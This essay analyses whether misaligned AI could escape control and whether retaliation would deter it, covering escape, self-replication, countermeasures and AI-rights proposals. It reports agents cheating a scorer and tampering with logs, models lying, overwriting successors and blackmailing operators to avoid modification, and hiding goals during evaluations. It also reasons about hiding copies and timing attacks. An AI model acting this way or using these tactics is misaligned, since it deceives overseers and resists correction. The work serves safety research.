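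No independent organisation has published a test of Control Room, which covers only OpenAI's research. OpenAI says it has separate ways to take down the models it sells, which run on more centralised systems. Shutting down a model also does not undo what it has already done. During a test, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Shutting the model down immediately would not have removed the package from those systems.

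In their October guidance, which also covers the stop button, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security. The agencies recommend giving agents access only to what a task requires and setting traps that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. They also recommend deciding in advance when to shut agents down, including when someone or something has tampered with the monitors.

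The agencies pay particular attention to escape, and tell developers to watch the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. They also recommend preserving the weights after an incident, as far as investigators need them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. So the AI might stop running but remain in storage, like OpenAI's prototype.

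All ten practices are voluntary. TechRadar's article also objects that the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and left out those that agents break into. Hugging Face was not testing an agent when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A victim needs its own records, stored where an intruder cannot alter them, because it may have to respond before any developer admits responsibility.

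Tests of shutdown systems would be more convincing if they involved many agents at once. An agent that stops when tested alone might, in a group, have already passed its passwords or unfinished work to another agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells a team of agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity.

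Responding quickly enough will also remain difficult. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the American standards agency. Participants warned that agents could cause harm faster than people could respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists planned work on collecting evidence and on dividing responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

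People might also have to shut down machines that the AI had taken over. RAND's players doubted that the US government could do this on a large scale. It would need to know which vehicles, robots and control systems were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players wanted physical switches, because an AI that controlled a robot's software could ignore a shutdown command sent over the network. But people who worried about security or civil rights might object to such switches in so many products.

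### Could a model escape and keep running?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems, but the models behind them were running on OpenAI's computers. A model could survive a shutdown there only if its weights and software to run them were on a computer elsewhere.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two models could launch working copies of themselves. One succeeded in five of its ten trials and the other in nine. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them access to their own weights, which were already public, so the models did not have to steal them from a guarded data centre.

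*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the problem into smaller tasks that cover getting money and computers, stealing weights, and setting up copies that would last. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, that fell to nine groups. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and steal weights that had simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build copies that would run reliably.

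Those models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their failures are little evidence of what current models can't do. Agents repeatedly got out of sandboxes in 2026, which suggests that some of the obstacles have shrunk. But breaking out of a sandbox is different from moving a huge file out of a company unnoticed and finding somewhere to run it.

As a rough estimate, suppose an escaped copy of an AI has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. Sending that one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. Holding it in memory would take at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running the copy would cost $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. At that price, the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline paid to DarkSide would keep one copy running for almost 21 years.

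One copy of the AI might therefore have little trouble paying its costs, especially if it could steal. But it would still depend on people for power and repairs, even if those people did not know what their customer was running. A cloud company can close an account that breaks its rules or stops paying. If the AI paid in cryptocurrency, issuers could freeze some of its savings, as they have frozen some of what North Korea stole.

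A copy could hide better if it ran on many computers in different places, with other copies ready to replace any that people found. Suppose there are *n* copies and investigators have the same chance *q* of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is

qⁿ

With q = 0.95 and 50 copies, this is only about 8%. In practice the searches would not be independent, because one copy's payments or messages could lead investigators to others. A cautious AI would therefore try to keep its copies separate, but that would make it harder for them to work together.

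Removing a program that has spread across many computers can take years. The Conficker worm began to spread in 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had already released a fix, and a coalition of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses that the worm's operators needed to control it, but a decade later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines. Conficker was small enough to run on an ordinary office computer, though, while a large AI model needs expensive chips that use a lot of power, so there are far fewer places to look for one.

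The developer would probably still have an identical copy of the model and could study how it behaved. The developer could also train better models, while the escaped AI would struggle to find enough computers to improve itself. If investigators found and shut down 45 of its 50 copies, the AI would survive but lose most of its ability to act.

### Drastic measures against an escaped copy

If an escaped AI threatened an imminent catastrophe, governments might not have time to hunt down its copies one by one. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer examined three faster options that a country could in principle use on its own, and found none reliable. All three could also do enormous damage to everyone else, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

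The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids across the area below. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Some streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but most lights there stayed on. Several satellites later failed.

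The pulse reaches only places with a direct line of sight to the explosion. From height *h*, the share of the Earth's surface in view is

h / (2 × (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. At 400 kilometres this is 3%, so it would take at least 34 explosions to cover the planet. The real number would be higher, because the areas would overlap and the pulse is weaker in some places than in others. A few well-shielded computers could still survive with their own generators.

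Hospitals, water systems, food distribution and the people trying to find the AI would all lose power. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack on them. RAND's players mentioned electromagnetic pulse weapons only as the most extreme option in a range that began with isolating a single infected data centre.

Shutting down the internet would destroy less equipment. Vermeer considers stopping an AI from spreading by interfering with systems such as the shared protocol that the internet's separate networks use to direct traffic to one another. But the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible, according to a summary of his work by the Ukrainian news site 112.ua.

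A government can shut down the internet within its borders more easily than governments could shut it down worldwide. Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for five days during the protests of January 2011, mostly by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. A worldwide shutdown would need the cooperation of thousands of companies and would interrupt payments, deliveries and medical care.

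It also might not stop the AI. A copy in a data centre with power could keep running without a connection. It would lose contact with other copies and distant targets, but it could wait for people to reconnect it, which they would soon be desperate to do. The people fighting it would also lose their own communications. Players in one of RAND's exercises worried about this and wanted a separate system that the AI could not have compromised.

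The remaining option is to use a specialised AI against the escaped one. It could find and delete copies of the escaped AI, or spread across networks and use up the computing power those copies needed. This might do the least harm if it worked. But the specialised AI would have to enter millions of computers without their owners' permission, so it would behave much like the escaped AI. Its effects would be hard to predict, and the escaped AI might exploit it. Developers would also need to build and test it before the emergency.

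Vermeer's conclusions apply to a worldwide catastrophe in progress. After a smaller attack, a sensible government would seize servers, freeze money and ask cloud companies to check their customers, rather than black out half a continent to destroy a few copies of a model. These methods are slower but much less harmful, and they work only where companies and governments cooperate. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for developing emergency protocols beforehand. RAND's players also wanted a detailed plan and did not think the United States had one.

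### Would governments work together?

RAND's players wanted a back channel to China so that officials on both sides could discuss a rogue AI before an emergency and coordinate during one. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, Axios reported.

A channel like this could prevent the worst mistake in RAND's exercise. If an AI running in one country attacked the other, officials in the first country could quickly say their government had not ordered it and share the addresses of the computers involved. The two governments could also warn each other before disconnecting networks or moving forces, so that neither mistook a defensive step for preparation for war.

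But governments would still have to decide whether to believe each other. A government that had launched an attack would have a strong reason to blame an escaped AI. A government that was telling the truth might have to prove it by handing over records that revealed how its most advanced models worked or how its intelligence agencies had traced the attack. Prosecutors also risk revealing secrets when they indict foreign hackers, but here the secrets would go to a rival during a crisis.

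Even governments that agreed which AI was responsible might not want to destroy it. A stolen copy of an advanced American model could be valuable to a country that can't build one. That country's government could study the model, use it for hacking, or let it operate in exchange for a share of what it stole. Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that mostly attack foreigners, and an AI that avoided attacking its host's citizens could offer a similar arrangement. The host could also deny that the AI was on its territory, and investigators might struggle to prove that it was.

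Other governments might exploit the confusion without helping the AI. RAND's players were very worried that China or another state would take advantage of the United States while it was dealing with the attack, and they wanted ways to deter this. Deterrence measures could make cooperation harder, since a country that sees its rival's forces on alert may be reluctant to switch off its own networks.

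Countries might also hold back because searching data centres and disconnecting suspicious machines would be disruptive. Even if every country would be safer if they all did this, each would prefer the others to bear most of the disruption. A country that had suffered little from the attack might do the least, even though the AI could use computers there to attack everyone else.

A few uncooperative countries could be enough to protect a copy of the AI. If 20 governments could each host it and each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse is about 36%. The true odds depend on how the governments influence one another. For example, a joint threat from the United States and China could make refusal much more likely, because those two countries make or control many of the chips and services a host would need.

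Hosts would also run a serious risk. The Taliban lost their government for sheltering al-Qaeda, and a state that protected an AI after a deadly attack could expect similar hostility. It would also have to trust an AI that had already attacked other people. RAND's players didn't know their rogue AI's goals, and it never communicated with them, so a government in that position could not be sure that the AI would spare it.

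The AI would also take a risk, because after escaping its developer it would depend on a host that controlled its electricity and could copy, study or sell it. Al-Qaeda's fugitives in Iran were out of American reach, but Iran locked them up and kept them as bargaining chips. A government could do the same to an AI much more easily, unless the AI had other copies that the government did not control.

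## Would a misaligned AI attack despite the risk of retaliation?

Some misaligned AIs would probably attack despite the risk. The threat of retaliation is most likely to deter an AI that weighs consequences and expects to become more powerful by waiting. It is less likely to deter an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, overestimates its own strength, or is so intent on a task that it never considers retaliation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been intent on a task.

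Unfortunately, the AI that retaliation deters most reliably may also be the most dangerous, because it could be waiting until nobody can retaliate.

### An AI that can afford to wait

An AI that expects to grow more powerful has a large stake, because a failed attack could cost it everything it hopes to gain later. Suppose it thinks it has an even chance of eventually controlling something worth 1,000, so its stake is worth 500. A limited attack now would gain it 10. People have a 90% chance of identifying it and a 90% chance of choosing to respond, but only a 10% chance of reaching what it depends on. Its expected loss is

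0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 500 = 40.5

This is four times the gain. With the same odds and only 100 at stake, the attack would have been worthwhile. A patient AI might therefore avoid a limited attack even if it thought it would probably get away with it.

A misaligned AI has more reason to wait because it depends on people for electricity and new chips. One reader objected that the AI Impacts post about this dependence overstated the problem's difficulty because it included no serious attempt to solve it from the AI's side. For example, an AI that seized the world's chips could run a tenth of them at a time and keep the rest as spares. That might give it decades to learn how to make more, but it would still need electricity from the first day.

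The argument also assumes the AI has long-term aims. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI without such aims might not care about its own survival, though it would have less reason to seize power. Dependence on others does not rule out an attack, since some people commit murder-suicide.

Waiting is also risky, because people might discover the AI's aims or a rival AI might take control first. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning now and would have a 50% chance in two years, but there is a 30% chance that someone will stop or replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 35% chance of winning, so it waits. Attacking now would be better only if the chance of being stopped or replaced were above 90%.

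### An AI that expects to be replaced

For many models, replacement is that likely. Developers often release new models within months, and a company has reason to replace even a fairly cooperative one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. A replacement whose goals overlap by 80% would be worth much more to the owner.

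Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that punishment cannot deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it cannot make the AI any worse off. Similarly, a person who already faces execution has little more to fear from committing another crime.

But a disruptive attack would rarely prevent a replacement and would usually hasten it. This AI might do better to copy itself elsewhere quietly or to influence how its developer trains the next model. Laboratory tests provide some evidence of such behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a version of OpenAI's o1 model that lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights, and other models that tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification. The essay concedes that models have tried to escape only rarely, and in contrived scenarios where they may have been playing a role.

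An AI facing replacement may also have more to lose than it seems, because developers might train its successor in much the same way and accidentally give it similar aims. Suppose replacement is 90% likely, but there is a 60% chance that the successor would share the AI's aims. If the AI doesn't attack, the chance that a model with different aims replaces it is then only 36%. If people would almost certainly retaliate against the whole family of models, an attack could eliminate much of the remaining 64% chance that the AI or a successor with its aims stays in use. Such an AI would have reason to behave well to protect its successor.

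### An AI that overestimates itself

In the "Leeroy Jenkins" argument about AI, a flawed system attacks too early and alerts people to the danger from more capable systems that are still preparing. The argument is named after a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft, who charges into a difficult battle while his teammates are still planning it and gets them all killed.

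An example shows why a premature attack might be likely. Suppose 1,000 AIs secretly want to take over, and each would need ten years to prepare. Each separately estimates how long it needs, and the estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years. Most of the AIs would attack at roughly the right time, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. On average, that AI attacks after about three and a half years, when it is far from ready. With only ten AIs, the first attack would come after about seven years, and with three, after a little over eight.

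The result depends on the AIs making different mistakes. A few companies train most advanced models, often on similar data, so their models may make similar mistakes. If shared errors accounted for 90% of the variance in the estimates, the first of the 1,000 attacks would come after about eight years on average. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate, and would then provide no more warning than a single AI.

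Other considerations make an early attack more likely. Developers build weaker models first, so the worst planners have the first chance to attack, and each has to act before it is replaced. An AI that judges its chances correctly might also attack, even at odds of one in a million, if it places an enormous value on winning. A failed attack could then lead other AIs to attack before people tighten security.

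The argument fails if AI improves so quickly that it goes from harmless to unbeatable before any flawed system has tried to attack. It also fails if taking over looks so difficult that even overconfident AIs plan to spend decades preparing, since a much better AI might arrive in that time and take over first. But high intelligence alone would not prevent an AI from misjudging the backlash, because it would have to predict how billions of people would react to something they had never experienced. Bin Laden badly misjudged how the United States would respond to his attack, even though he had far more evidence to go on.

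### An AI that is trying to finish a task

Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that many of the Hugging Face agents believed the tasks in their hacking test, ExploitGym, were impossible, so they looked for other ways to get credit. Some tried to replace the software they were supposed to break into with modified versions, and some set tripwires to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents didn't need a hidden ambition or a poor estimate of their strength to act this way.

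According to Greenblatt, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, partly by tampering with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

Fear of retaliation seems to have had little influence on this behaviour. The tampering suggests that some agents cared whether the scorer would detect their cheating, but it doesn't show that they considered the risk that OpenAI would lock away their model or that California would sue the company. An agent can plan well enough to hack a company without considering most of the consequences.

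At least one agent refused to take part. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the agent suspected that another agent was using a Hugging Face account to upload harmful datasets, and called this "malicious" in its reasoning. It apparently objected to the attack itself rather than to the risk of being caught. If so, training agents to refuse such work may prevent more attacks of this kind than threatening them would.

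Developers can also respond to an attack by training the model not to repeat it, which works even if the model never thinks about punishment. The risk is that training suppresses the behaviour only in the situations developers test. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies currently retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

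### Would an AI that could win give any warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest objection to relying on retaliation. They argue that an AI capable of becoming superintelligent and killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to shut it down. In their view, people would essentially have lost by the time such an AI was an opponent. If they are right, the threat of retaliation deters only attacks that would have failed anyway.

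Even so, those attacks are worth deterring. September 11 failed to achieve bin Laden's main aim but killed nearly 3,000 people. Some AIs may also be capable of harm but not certain to win. An AI that thought it had a 60% chance of victory would still have to consider what would happen if it lost.

A more ambitious reply is that failed attacks could protect people from later, stronger AIs. If a weak AI attacks and fails, governments might limit the development of all advanced AI, and an AI capable of winning might never be built. This would work only if the limits came in time and covered other developers and countries.

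Disasters have sometimes turned countries against a technology, but not always. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. But France went on building them. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the COVID pandemic. Researchers still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory leak, but even the possibility did not end the riskiest experiments on viruses, which were continuing largely unchecked around the world as of August 2025.

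The attacks of 2026 are the most direct test of the reply so far, and they give it only limited support because governments did not impose a general limit on AI development. Further attacks might add to the pressure for one. If each failed attack had an independent 10% chance of producing a binding limit, ten attacks would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. But if people got used to the attacks and the chance halved after each one, ten would have only about a 19% chance.

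Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot that might be the last in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This was her impression rather than a measurement, but she had studied the agents' behaviour closely. She also expected very rapid progress over the following six months.

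Learning from a failed attack may also get harder. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, to search the records, because they did not have time to read them all by hand. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had. A more capable model might hide evidence about its own copies. Later AIs could also read published accounts of how people caught the earlier ones.

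Successful deterrence would also weaken this reply. If fear of retaliation kept every weak AI from attacking, people would get no warning shots. The first attack might then be a large one by an AI that was confident of winning, and people might be less prepared for it.

### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control but could still defeat in a conflict. In their model, humans and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, so what a company considers routine maintenance may count as an attack. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

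| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

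Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that attacking is better than having to defend and that a successful attacker takes what the other side would have used. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better.

In this model, the threat of retaliation discourages small attacks but makes total ones more attractive. An AI that killed one executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, so it would have reason to wait until it could disable everyone who might respond. Humans have a similar reason to disable the AI permanently, because it could prepare a counterattack if it survived.

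The model does not apply to an AI that people can still reliably switch off, because it has little to gain by attacking. It also does not apply to an AI strong enough to win with almost no losses, because the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

### Giving an AI something to keep

People could change the AI's choice by giving it more to lose. The simplest way would be to promise not to delete it. Suppose that under this promise, if the owners make the AI work and it obeys, it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war, which would give it 1,000, and the owners prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

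This solution is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide when the AI obeyed. The AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so no division would satisfy both. The promise would also cost the owners money, and they would be tempted to break it if they expected the AI to grow stronger, so the AI would have reason to doubt them from the start.

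Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI could agree to develop a vaccine, for instance, in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce that agreement, but it couldn't enforce a promise by either side never to destroy the other, because a successful attack might leave no functioning court.

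In their example, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Because trade leaves both sides better off, each has a reason to keep the other alive.

Their calculation ignores the fact that people, and perhaps AIs, value later benefits less. Their suggestion that including this would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed holds only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, all future trade is worth at most 3,000, and no number of exchanges can match the 5,000 from an attack. A 0.1% chance before each exchange that the arrangement will end has the same effect. Trade can therefore outweigh a likely victory only if it grows quickly or both sides expect it to last.

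Trust also matters, because attacking is still the best response to an opponent that is about to attack. Let T be the value of lasting trade and p the AI's confidence that humans will trade peacefully. If it has to choose once, at the start, it does better by trading only if

p > 1,000 / (T − 4,000)

If trade is worth 10,000, the AI needs to be about 17% confident that people intend to trade. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% confident, and at 5,001, 99.9%. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help here too, because granting them would show that people intended to trade.

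If AIs could own property, courts could also punish them more mildly, by fining them or barring them from certain kinds of business. An AI that had already committed a small offence would then still have a reason to avoid another. At present, an AI that expects deletion for any sign of misalignment has no such reason.

### Objections to the proposal

An AI could trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on becoming strong enough to win, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power would attack sooner without rights, so in their model rights can only delay the conflict. But the delay could make things worse, because people might have beaten the weaker AI and then decided not to build another.

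To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from buying weapons or political influence. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. They might also have to report how they use their computing power. These rules would help only if people could detect violations, and an AI planning an attack would have a strong reason to hide them.

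Humans might also end up with nothing worth selling to an AI. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain from hiring them, because its time might be worth more elsewhere. If an hour of its computing time produced $1,000 of research, it would gain by paying someone $50 for a repair that would otherwise take that hour. But if the energy and land needed to keep people alive were worth more to the AI than their work, it would be better off without them.

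Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people who trade also have families, neighbours and similar physical needs, and they can't copy themselves or expect to become a thousand times more capable.

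The model also treats humanity as one player and AIs as another. In reality, one company might break its contracts while the rest kept theirs, and an AI might respond by attacking people who had treated it fairly. One AI's attack could also lead governments to cancel every AI's rights. An honest AI would then be less confident that trade would last, because that would depend on other AIs as well as on humans.

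Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise to ban the creation of such AIs until developers can make them safe. They consider AI rights because they doubt that governments will manage such a ban.

### Where the comparison with human attackers fails

An AI copy may care much less about its own survival than a person does. Mother Jones reports that some of the Hugging Face agents wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One reasoned that "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make its own test attempt fail. This suggests that threatening to stop one copy may have little effect if others can continue the work. It does not prove that the agents had a settled view about death, because each attempt was going to end anyway.

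Human organisations also include people who are willing to die. The September 11 hijackers expected to die, but bin Laden went into hiding. Even a group that can replace its leader loses that person's experience and contacts. A group of identical AI copies might lose almost nothing if one disappeared. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies that share the same goals and can coordinate as a single decision-maker. To deter the copies, people would have to threaten those goals.

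Shutting down an AI is also less final than killing a person. OpenAI could in principle run its stored prototype again, and an AI might see storage as a delay. But if the AI had a goal with a deadline, a long delay could be as bad as deletion.

Retraining has no close human equivalent, because a developer can try to change an AI's aims directly, while prison usually leaves a prisoner's beliefs in place. An AI that wanted to preserve its aims might fear retraining more than being shut down while copies with those aims survived elsewhere. After successful retraining, however, any further punishment would fall on a system that no longer had the attacker's aims.

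Developers can also put copies of an AI through the same situation thousands of times to see how often they attack, which is impossible with a human attacker such as bin Laden. But the AI may recognise that it is being tested. According to Salib and Goldstein, when Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of Claude, the model reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it had passed every evaluation.

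Finally, the backlash might fall mainly on AIs whose aims the attacker does not share. An AI might have no reason to care about a successor that its developer was training to have different aims. It might even benefit if a public outcry delayed that successor, as long as people did not shut down the attacker first. To avoid being shut down, it would have a motive to make its attack look like a rival's work, as the GRU did at the 2018 Winter Olympics.
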